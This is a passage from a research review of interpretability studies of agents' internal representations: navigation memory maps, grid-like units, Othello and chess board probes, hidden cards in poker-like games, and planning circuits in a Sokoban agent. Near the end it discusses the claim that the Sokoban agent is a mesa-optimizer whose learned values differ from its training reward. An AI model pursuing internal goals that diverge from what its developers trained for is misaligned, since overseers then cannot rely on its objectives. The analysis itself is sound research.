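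The transplant is also limited evidence that the first agent uses the layout information in its memory. The second agent learned to read these memories during training, so it works like a large probe whose output is a route. Its success shows that the memory contains layout information another network can learn to use, but the first agent might not use it. Researchers could test this more directly by putting the memory back into the original agent at S, without retraining, and seeing whether it now takes the shorter route. Better still, they could change what the memory holds about one doorway and see whether the agent avoids that doorway.

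*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) intervenes on the original agent, a recurrent network trained only for reward in mazes. Disturbing the most important dimensions of its recurrent state made it navigate much worse. This shows that the agent needs those dimensions, but not whether they hold a map. Showing that they do would require an edit to the state that sends the agent to a specific place.

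### Drawing a map from the memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a convolutional decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final recurrent state. The plan showed which places within 2.5 meters of the agent's route were free and which were blocked. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, the area marked in both divided by the area marked in either. The overlap averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones.

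Training evidently makes the layout easier to recover, but the maps depend partly on the decoder as well as the agent's memory. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, because it had learned what houses usually look like. Another useful baseline would be to run the same decoder on a list of the positions the agent had visited. Every visited position is open floor, so a good memory of the path might be enough to reach 32.5% without a separate record of walls.

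The memory retains a lot about the path. Other decoders estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 meter, compared with 3.2 meters for decoders given memory from an unrelated episode. The decoders given memory from the same episode made larger errors for positions on detours. Wijmans and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what helps it reach the goal.

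This is plausible, but an evenly fading memory could produce a similar pattern. The researchers divided each error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions. That distance tends to be small when the agent has looped back, which inflates the error. A decoder with incomplete information also tends to guess steady progress, so it is most wrong about unusual stretches. The transplant gives some independent support for selective memory, because the second agent leaves out the detours. An agent that had forgotten both the dead end and the way around it could walk into the same dead end again, so the memory must at least favor the route that worked.

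### Agents that can see

When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map test on an agent with a depth camera, they found no convincing map. They used two measures, which gave opposite answers:

| Agent and measure | Trained agent's memory | Untrained agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, overlap with true map | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera, overlap with true map | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Depth camera, balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

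Balanced accuracy is the average of a decoder's accuracy on free places and on blocked places, so a decoder with no information scores 50%. By this measure, the untrained memory contains almost nothing about the layout, even though it has the higher overlap. A decoder can get a high overlap by drawing much the same plausible plan every time, so balanced accuracy is probably the better guide. It suggests that the trained agent remembers something about the layout, but much less than a usable floor plan.

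Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can see the wall in front of it, so it has less need to remember it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the camera as the cause, because the sighted agent also had a large visual network and different training and test houses. Wijmans and colleagues also point out that the sighted agent may store its surroundings in a form the decoder missed, such as a rough graph of connected places. They could not use the transplant to check, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest route. A direct test would be to train agents with cameras of different ranges. If the explanation is right, the decoded maps should improve as the range gets shorter.

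Other researchers have decoded more local information from sighted agents. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) found information about which nearby places the agent could reach, whether its target was visible and how far it had come from the start. Masking certain individual neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied a physical robot over 262 episodes. It decoded from the robot's memory which parts of the surrounding 3 by 3 meters were occupied and where the robot was about to go, but found no evidence of correct long-term plans. These results fit the idea that a sighted agent remembers enough to handle its immediate surroundings and relies on its camera for the rest.

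### Grid-like units

The blind agents got their position from a sensor, but an animal in the dark has to estimate its position by adding up its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Mammals have neurons called grid cells that are thought to help with this. Each fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained an LSTM to track a simulated agent's position from its movements (path integration) in a square arena 2.2 meters wide. The network received the agent's speed and rate of turning, and learned to predict the activity of simulated neurons that encode position and heading. After 15 seconds, its position estimates were off by an average of 16 centimeters, compared with 91 for an untrained network. In the layer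 after the LSTM, 129 of 512 units (25.2%) had become active at locations that formed a hexagonal grid. The share was about the same in each of 100 retrained networks.

This network learned its position from labels, so its grid-like units don't show that an agent can learn where it is from reward alone. The grid-like units also appeared only with regularization, in particular dropout, which randomly silenced half of the units in their layer at each training step.

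Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent trained for reward. Whenever the agent reached its goal, it stored the layer's activity there as a "goal grid code", which it could later compare with the activity at its current position. When the researchers replaced the stored code with one from a random place in the arena, the agent went straight to that place and circled it. This is stronger causal evidence than the blind-agent transplant, because the same agent followed the edited memory to a predictable location. The experiment was also easier to design, because the agent had a separate input for the goal and the researchers knew exactly what to replace.

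A hexagonal pattern on its own is weaker evidence that a network tracks its own movement. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like units in networks that had no recurrence and performed non-spatial tasks. A recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), describes models in which training for an efficient code of position produces hexagonal patterns without path integration, and adding path integration makes the patterns of different units line up. The hexagons may therefore reflect efficient encoding of position more than tracking of movement. Even a perfect estimate of position would contain no information about where the walls are.

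### What prediction adds to reward

Training an agent only for reward does not push it to remember a room that never affects its return. Researchers can encourage that memory by also training the agent to predict what it will see. For example, the agent has to remember the part of the room behind it to predict the view when it turns around.

Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, trained recurrent networks on prediction alone, using data from an agent that moved at random. One method trained the network to predict the next image. Another, contrastive predictive coding, trained it to distinguish the true future observation from a random one, up to 30 steps ahead. They then trained classifiers to read the agent's position and heading from the recurrent state.

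In a small grid world where the agent saw only the squares around it, the decoded belief at first covered many positions. It narrowed as the agent moved, and shrank to three neighboring squares when a wall came into view at step 32. In a 3D world with two identical hallways, the decoded belief stayed divided between them until the agent could see out of the exit.

This looks like a belief state, but the classifier may be computing the probabilities itself from simpler memories, such as the network's recent moves and the fact that it had seen no wall.

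Guo and colleagues also found that the networks remembered objects only when the objects mattered for prediction. In one environment, objects had no effect, and their positions could no longer be decoded once the agent looked away. In another, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, which completely changed what it saw next, and the networks kept track of objects out of view. When the agent had seen only one of two objects, the decoded belief about the other excluded places where the agent had looked and found nothing.

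How far ahead a network has to predict strongly affects what its memory learns. In theory, predicting one step ahead is enough to teach a network about the more distant future, as with the small transformers trained on next tokens. But Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, point out that the last few images nearly determine the next one. A network can predict it well without long-term memory, so the memory gets almost no training signal. An observation many steps ahead depends much more on the layout.

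Gregor and colleagues tested what a navigation agent remembers in a simulated city of randomly placed buildings. The network received only a first-person view, yet a decoder could draw an overhead map from its recurrent state, adding buildings as they came into view and keeping them after they disappeared. Training the network to predict further ahead improved the maps up to a point. Contrastive training gave the best estimates of the agent's position but poor maps, perhaps because position alone is enough to tell one moment from another. Training the network to generate future images gave the best maps.

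The city experiment involved no reward. When the researchers trained prediction and reward together in other 3D environments, the agents learned faster, but the map became either harder to form or harder to decode. Predicting further ahead improved the maps but didn't increase reward. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the agents could steer by permanent landmarks on the horizon and didn't need the map. This supports the explanation for the missing map in the agent with a depth camera, and it also means that an agent with a better decoded map won't necessarily perform better.

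The representations a network learns also depend on the experience it is trained on. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) trained the same predictive model on data from simulated agents that explored to different degrees. Exploration led to spatially organized representations, while the pursuit of reward disrupted them. Training on the recorded paths of real mice gave a similar contrast. The Guo and Gregor experiments used random movement and trips between random places, which may have made maps more likely to form than if the agents had pursued reward.

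### Agents that follow instructions

Newer navigation agents often build on vision-language models and follow instructions given in words. Much of their memory is outside the recurrent state. Current systems track their situation with cognitive maps, stored images or external 3D tools, according to *LookStep* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The LookStep agent decides whether to store each observation in a limited-size memory, labels those it stores by role, and reaches its goal in 49.7% of test episodes in unseen buildings. *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026) describes the task as a POMDP but cautions that the agent's memory is "not necessarily an exact Bayesian belief state".

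*Theory of Space* (2026) has multimodal models report a map at each step as they explore, and scores the maps for accuracy, stability and whether the model tracks its own position. Because these maps are stated beliefs, a good one doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its next move, and a poor one might reflect trouble writing the map down. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to look for maps inside a language model in grid worlds. It finds rough maps that give the approximate locations of the agent and its goal but little detail about walls.

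*LCLA* (2026) shows that an agent can steer using a vector from which a linear probe can hardly recover the goal's position. The vector its action network uses is first computed with privileged information about the goal and obstacles. A vision-language model then learns to predict that vector from what the agent can observe. Linear probes recovered the goal's position perfectly from the original vectors (R² = 1.000) but hardly at all from the predicted ones (R² near zero). Yet the same action network steered in the same direction from both versions 84.3% of the time.

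The match is far from complete, with correlations of only 0.56 and 0.60 for the wheel commands. The experiment also concerns the goal's current location rather than a remembered layout. Still, the predicted vector must contain something about the goal's direction that the action network can use and a linear probe for coordinates doesn't recover. For an agent like this, researchers may learn more by probing for the variable that controls the action, such as whether the goal is to the left, than by looking for a map.

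## What do game-playing models represent about boards, cards and opponents?

Games suit this kind of research because their rules are exact and a program can record every board and every hidden card. The experiment that started much of the work used Othello, in which both players can see the whole board, but the model was not given the board.

### The board behind a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as "A4", and learned to predict the next one. It received neither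 the rules nor a picture of the board, so the board was a hidden variable. The moves fully determine the board, though, so an ideal belief would assign a probability of 1 to a single board.

After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorized games.

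They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. This suggested that the model stored the board in nonlinear form, but *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* points out that the activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, from which a powerful enough nonlinear probe could work out the board.

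Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had performed poorly because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Linear probes trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for those trained on black and white.

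To see why, let m be +1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's color, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × p

If the network stores m and p separately, no weighted sum of them gives c. The same direction indicates "black" before one move and "white" before the next, so the two cancel when a linear probe has to fit both. Linear probes had the same problem in the lamp maze. A nonlinear probe can multiply m and p to get c.

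This also explains the 75%. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and about 53% of squares are empty on average over a game. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and disc colors at chance would therefore be right about 76% of the time.

Both groups also edited the model's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their probe's output for the disc changed. They repeated this at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise draw on the unedited board. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the "mine" or "yours" direction for the square at each layer. They then counted the illegal moves among the model's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them, based on the edited board. The average was 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.10 with one. When the edit erased a disc, the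 average was 0.02.

The edits are strong evidence that the model uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves. According to Nanda and colleagues, the edits in the original study worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Memorized sequences of legal moves can't explain that result, because no such sequence leads to those boards.

Later work found similar representations in chess models. *Emergent World Beliefs* describes a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues in which linear probes recovered the pieces on each square, and editing those features predictably changed the model's move probabilities. It also describes Karvonen's 2024 finding that a chess model estimated the players' skill. Skill is a more interesting hidden variable than the board because even an ideal reader of the game could only estimate it from the moves.

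### Does a readable board make a world model?

A model might represent the board at most positions and still lack a coherent world model, which would treat a position the same way however the game reached it. Legal moves are weak evidence of coherence. In Connect Four, for example, a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will play legally for most of the game.

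*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) proposes two stricter tests that use only a model's outputs. The first takes two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The same continuations are legal after both lists, so a coherent model should accept the same continuations after each. The second takes two lists that lead to different positions and checks whether the model recognizes continuations that are legal after only one of them. These continuations may have to be several moves long, because different positions can allow the same next moves.

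Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their outputs included streets that don't exist, and detours often made them fail. The researchers also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did well, and the one trained on championship games did badly.

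The championship version had already looked weaker in the original study, where it predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time and even the best nonlinear probes misread 9.4% of its squares. It was trained on only about 112,000 games, all played by people trying to win, so either the small number of games or their lack of variety could explain the weaker results. Nanda and colleagues edited the version trained on random games, so the strongest evidence that a model represents the board and the best coherence results come from the same model.

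In a second paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned trained models on new tasks, using a small amount of data whose answers depended on the true state. They then checked whether each model generalized as if it were using that state. Transformers trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well but did not apply Newton's law of gravity when fine-tuned to predict forces. Othello models tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

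This suggests that a model may not reuse what it represents. The model may still represent the full board, because a model trained to predict next moves can keep distinctions between boards in its middle layers and drop them in its last ones. The small transformers in the Shai study treated distinctions between beliefs in much the same way.

Another objection, made in the post *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), is that Othello-GPT works out the board using many independent rules, each for a small part of it, instead of one general procedure. One rule might be that if I have just played A4, and B4 is yours and C4 is mine, then B4 becomes mine. Such local rules can be quite effective at identifying legal moves, because whether I may play on a particular square depends only on the lines through it, which contain at most 27 other squares. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning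 Systems* (2026), by contrast, describes legality as depending on the whole board.

Nanda and colleagues found some evidence of shortcuts. If the model worked out the board first and then the legal moves, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes readable first, and this became more common toward the end. By then most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so the model may be able to use simpler clues, such as which discs surround an empty square. But board edits still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model was still using the board.

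A model can have both local rules and a board representation, since it could use the rules to compute the board. But these rules may fail on arrangements that were rare in training, even if a probe reads the board almost perfectly on ordinary games. The coherence tests are useful because they check for such failures.

Other researchers have defended the world-model interpretation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a compelling example of a model that tracks something outside itself. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. The models reached up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding, which connects the features to the board without labeled examples. These results make it unlikely that the board features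 are a quirk of one network or one probe, but they don't answer the objection about coherence.

### Simulators learned from pixels

Some agents include a network trained explicitly to simulate a game. Zhang (2026) probed two such simulators on the Atari games Breakout and Pong in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The table gives the best R² of linear probes in Breakout, where a ball bounces between a paddle and a wall of bricks.

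| What the probe received | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

We can't learn anything about the simulators from the paddle and score results, because the same probe can read both from the pixels. The simulators seem to make the ball easier to find. But the pixel probe's R² for the ball was negative, meaning it did worse than always guessing the average position. This is typical of an overfitted regression with thousands of inputs, so a better pixel probe might narrow the gap.

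Probing the part of IRIS that turns frames into tokens gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that follows adds only 0.02. The ball is usually visible, so finding it takes perception rather than memory. Its speed and direction would test memory better, since a single frame doesn't reveal them, but Zhang didn't probe for them.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions and found that larger shifts changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as evidence that IRIS uses the representations, but reports no comparison with random directions, and a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. The Othello edits were more convincing because they changed the predictions to specific moves the researchers had worked out in advance.

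### Cards that stay hidden

In poker, even a player with perfect memory is uncertain about the opponents' cards. *Emergent World Beliefs* trained a small GPT-2-style transformer on over two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The simulated players differed in how often they bluffed, how readily they called and how much they bet. The model learned to fill in missing parts of each hand's written record.

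The first probes predicted the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was about 80% accurate, and a probe with a hidden layer was about 98% accurate. The data contained too few straights and flushes to test those ranks. The player's own cards and the shared cards on the table determine the rank, so decoding it is like decoding the board in Othello and involves no belief about hidden cards.

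The second test comes closer to measuring a belief. The researchers hid every private card except player one's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's chance of winning, which they had estimated by simulation. The probe's predictions correlated moderately with those estimates (0.59), accounting for about 35% of the variation. The chance of winning is only one number that depends on the belief. The paper doesn't compare the activations with the full probability distribution over opponents' cards, and it reports no probe for those cards. Much of the correlation could come from recognizing good cards. Results for an untrained network or for a probe on the visible cards would help to check this, but the paper reports neither.

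Two versions of the paper describe the probes differently. The abstract for a November 2025 conference presentation calls the representations "linearly decodable" and suggests that language models approximate Bayesian updates. The December abstract attributes the decoding to "primarily nonlinear probes" and makes no claim about updates. The December wording fits the results better, since the nonlinear probe did much better on hand rank and was the only kind of probe reported for the chance of winning.

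The difference matters because the paper's linear link between belief and prediction also applies to the chance of winning, so a linear probe should be able to read that chance if the model stores its belief in linear form. Both readings were also strongest in the early layers, where the model has done little processing, which makes it more likely that the nonlinear probe computed part of the result itself.

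The paper also notes that the activations form triangles when plotted in two dimensions, resembling the belief triangles of small transformers, and suggests that the corners could represent confident beliefs about hand rank. But a player who can see the cards knows the current rank, so if the triangles represent beliefs, they must be beliefs about something else.

Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained an agent to play two-player Indian rummy and probed its activations for the opponent's cards. Each player holds 13 cards and on each turn takes one from the deck or the face-up discard pile, then discards one. A linear probe picked the 13 cards the opponent was most likely to hold and correctly identified 47.2% of the actual hand, or about six cards. Simple card counting, which treats every card not known to be elsewhere as equally likely, identified 37.3%, or about five.

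Mohan concludes that the agent models the opponent's hand, but the card-counting baseline is too weak to show this. When the opponent takes a card from the discard pile, everyone knows the opponent holds it until it is discarded, yet the baseline gives it the same probability as a card nobody has seen. The agent's input lists every card the opponent has picked up, so the probe could identify its extra card from that list alone. A probe on the raw input would show whether the agent infers anything more, such as that an opponent who took the seven of hearts probably holds the six or the eight.

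*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) reports little evidence that agents represent hidden cards in Skyjo, a game in which players try to finish with a low total and many of their cards start face down. Haile trained a standard MuZero agent, which learns its own model of a game and uses it to search ahead. Linear probes on its activations had a negative R² for the total value of its own face-down cards and for that of the opponent's. A second agent also learned to predict the winner and each player's final rank, and received information about whose point of view to take. At its best, this agent won 75.3% of its games against the first, but probes on its activations had an R² of only 0.076 for its own hidden cards and 0.168 for the opponent's.

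Haile concludes that the standard agent discards this information. However, the same probes recovered the number of face-down cards from its activations with an R² of 0.75. The average Skyjo card is worth about 5, so multiplying the number of hidden cards by 5 should predict their total better than a constant guess. Overfitting probably explains part of the negative scores, since the 44,179 recorded steps came from only 150 games and a face-down card stays the same until someone turns it over or replaces it. Even a perfect belief would score well below an R² of 1, because nobody knows what these cards are. A fairer test would compare each probe's prediction with the best estimate a player could make.

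### What another player intends

Another player's goal or strategy can also be a hidden variable. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) studied three simulated agents that earned reward for covering three landmarks without colliding. Each agent could see the others' positions but not their destinations. A linear probe on the first hidden layer of one agent's network predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It was more accurate than probes on the agent's observations, so the network had made the information easier to extract.

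Some of the probe's accuracy could come from the agent's own plan. If an agent is heading for landmark 1 and the team usually spreads out, each partner will probably end up at 2 or 3, so a probe that read only the agent's own target could be right about half the time. The higher scores probably also reflect something about the partner, though perhaps only which landmark it is closest to. The partner's final landmark was also not fixed at the start, so the label reflects how the agents moved together more than a hidden intention. Giving each partner a secret goal at the start would make a cleaner test.

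The ordinary training method also produced agents with favorite landmarks. In one run, the third agent covered the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes. Matiisen and colleagues then paired it with two agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. The team completed its task 78% of the time when the free landmark was the third agent's favorite, but only 2% or 5% of the time when it was one of the other two. An agent that inferred its partners' intentions and acted on them would have gone to whichever landmark was free. When the researchers shuffled the agents' roles during training, as they did for the probe experiment, the agents worked about as well with the fixed partners as with each other.

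There is more evidence on how language models represent other players. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, in three kinds of game. In the first, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. The second was a simplified poker with one private card per player. The third was The Chameleon, a word game in which one player, the chameleon, secretly doesn't know the word the others share. Linear probes read the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity more accurately than the models stated them when asked.

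The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on labeled games and the models were not. For the unknown strategy, the probe may also do some of the inference itself. The best estimate of how often an opponent plays A is roughly the share of past rounds in which it did. The researchers could read individual past actions from Llama's activations, and a linear probe can average them. Sobotka and colleagues compared their probes with random and most-common answers, but a probe trained on the game history would be a better baseline.

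They also tested whether the decoded beliefs changed correctly as new evidence arrived. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another 40%. By Bayes' rule, seeing A should double the odds of the first type, and seeing B should divide them by three. In general, the log odds of type z over type z′ should change by

log [π_z(a) / π_z′(a)]

where π_z(a) is the probability that type z takes the observed action a. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between this ideal change and the change in the decoded belief. It was highest early in the game, then fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the two-action game and by the third turn of the other two. The changes also became too small, as if the models gave too little weight to new evidence. This test is much closer to the definition of a belief than a single accuracy score, although errors in the probe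 could account for some of the decline.

In about 70% of trials of the two-action game, steering the models along the probe directions moved their choices toward those they made against an opponent who really had the target strategy. Chance would be 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, steering did no better than chance. These edits are much less reliable than the ones in Othello, where changing a disc in the model's representation nearly always led to the right new set of legal moves. A weak result could mean that the models make little use of what they represent about an opponent, or that steering along the probe direction is a poor way to change that representation.

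## Can remembered goals and plans be found and changed?

A simulator records an agent's position at every step, which gives researchers labels for as many activations as they need, but it doesn't record the agent's goal. Researchers have to infer the goal from the agent's later behaviour or set it in training by choosing what earns reward. Either label can be wrong, because several goals can lead to the same behaviour, and an agent rewarded for reaching cheese in the top right corner of a maze may have learned only to go to the corner.

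In the two best-studied cases, Sokoban and a maze with cheese in it, the agent always sees the whole board, although an observer can't see the agent's intentions. Memory is harder to demonstrate when the agent sees everything, because the agent could work out each move afresh instead of remembering a plan.

### A plan drawn on the board

Bush and colleagues asked whether a model-free agent, which has no built-in simulator of its environment, can plan. They define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. Their agent played Sokoban on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. It could push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push could make a level unsolvable.

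The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. Before each move, it runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Each layer's recurrent state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The agent trained for 250 million moves.

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will push the next box off it. Each concept takes the value up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could assign these labels only after the episode ended, by looking back at what the agent had done.

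Each probe took as input the 32 numbers at a single square. It had one weight per number for each class, or 160 parameters in total, which left little room for the probe to compute a route itself. The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the probe finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it predicts that class.

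For box pushes, probes on the second layer had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes on the same square of the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The agent's own movements were harder to read. Probes on the third layer scored about 0.80 to 0.84 for these, while probes on the raw board scored at most 0.23.

A single square of the board reveals little about where a box will go, so that baseline is easy to beat. Using a three-by-three patch of the board raised the scores for box pushes to about 0.41, less than half the scores from a patch of the same size in the agent's activations. The whole board contains everything needed to solve the level, so no probe could find information in the agent that isn't already on the board. The comparison shows that the network has done much of the computation needed to turn the board into a route.

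### Watching the plan form

Bush and colleagues then ran the probes at every tick and drew the results on the board as arrows. The arrows formed paths between boxes and targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once, which resembles bidirectional search.

The arrows also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, they first traced a short route down a corridor to a nearby target, but a box pushed that way would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that kept the level solvable. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in only some levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some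 routes as complete and stop searching.

The researchers designed the levels in those examples by hand, but they also took measurements. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves. In another set of levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target closed off a corridor with a second box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. A search that works backward from the far end would also need more time for longer corridors.

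The agent's ability to benefit from extra time also developed during the same part of training as the plan representations. This is weaker evidence, for the same reason that the correlations in the Lambrechts study are.

### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

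| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar length worked surprisingly often, probably because there are only two routes, so anything that diverts the agent from the short one sends it down the long one. Success varied widely from one random vector to another. The probe's vectors still did much better, except on box routes in the first layer, where the margin was only 25 points.

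A further experiment avoids this problem by making the agent play better instead of worse. The researchers built 200 more levels with a corridor that a hasty push would block, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Adding the vector for "the agent will step here, heading into the corridor" at the corridor's entrance let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. Random damage to a network rarely helps it solve a puzzle, so this is good evidence that the vector represents what the probe suggests. The results also depended on the layer. In the second layer, the edit to the agent's path worked very well, but an edit meant to make the agent push the nearest box aside did no better than a random vector.

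In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had teams of AI agents repeat the investigation. (Chung also worked on the original study.) The teams received the trained Sokoban agent and the question of whether it plans, but not the findings, and had no internet access. On average, they recovered 8.33 of the study's 11 findings. They were better at finding representations with probes than at testing them with interventions, and they missed the bidirectional search. The teams' language models may have been trained on the original paper, but other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, so recall probably doesn't explain much of the result.

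### The circuit behind the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how such an agent builds its plan. They studied a separately trained network of the same design, which played on ten-by-ten boards. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number per square. They inspected every channel and identified 59 as path channels. In a path channel for "box, right", for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The researchers could read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

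The network's weights show how it fills them in. Suppose a box is at the left end of an otherwise empty row and a target is at the right end.

1. One set of weights responds to the image of the board. It raises the "right" channel on a few squares next to the box and a few next to the target.
2. A second set, the plan extension kernels, copies high values to neighboring squares. Some of these kernels lengthen the path forward from the box and others lengthen it backward from the target, until the two segments meet. Weaker kernels allow turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's.
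3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. Where two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and the slightly stronger one wins. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

Some path channels hold plans for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push while a short-term channel handles the first. Once the first push is over, the second moves to a short-term channel.

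Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the agent relies on remembered plans. They set a channel's previous value to zero at each step, so the network could use only what it could recompute from the latest board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Zeroing the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, while zeroing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The agent depends on plans it has kept, even though it could in principle plan afresh at every move. Rao and Georgeff recommended a similar approach for agents with limited time to deliberate.

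Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels to make the agent choose a different next move. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits using probe directions worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. They conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That seems fair for the probe of the agent's movements, but edits using the box probe worked almost as often as edits to the box channels.

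If the extension kernels build paths, strengthening them should help the agent build longer ones. The researchers multiplied these kernels by 1.4, and the agent then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, 16 times the area of the boards it had trained on. They analyzed one network closely and found the same kinds of kernel in four others. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also argue that its learned values differ from the reward it was trained on. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the path channels don't record how long a path is. The agent tends to choose short paths because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the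 longer of two paths.

The evidence for an internal search is strong. The evidence about the agent's goal is less direct, because its tendency to bring boxes to targets comes from the weights that start paths at the targets. Researchers can read and change the agent's planned route, but this account includes no separate variable for its goal.

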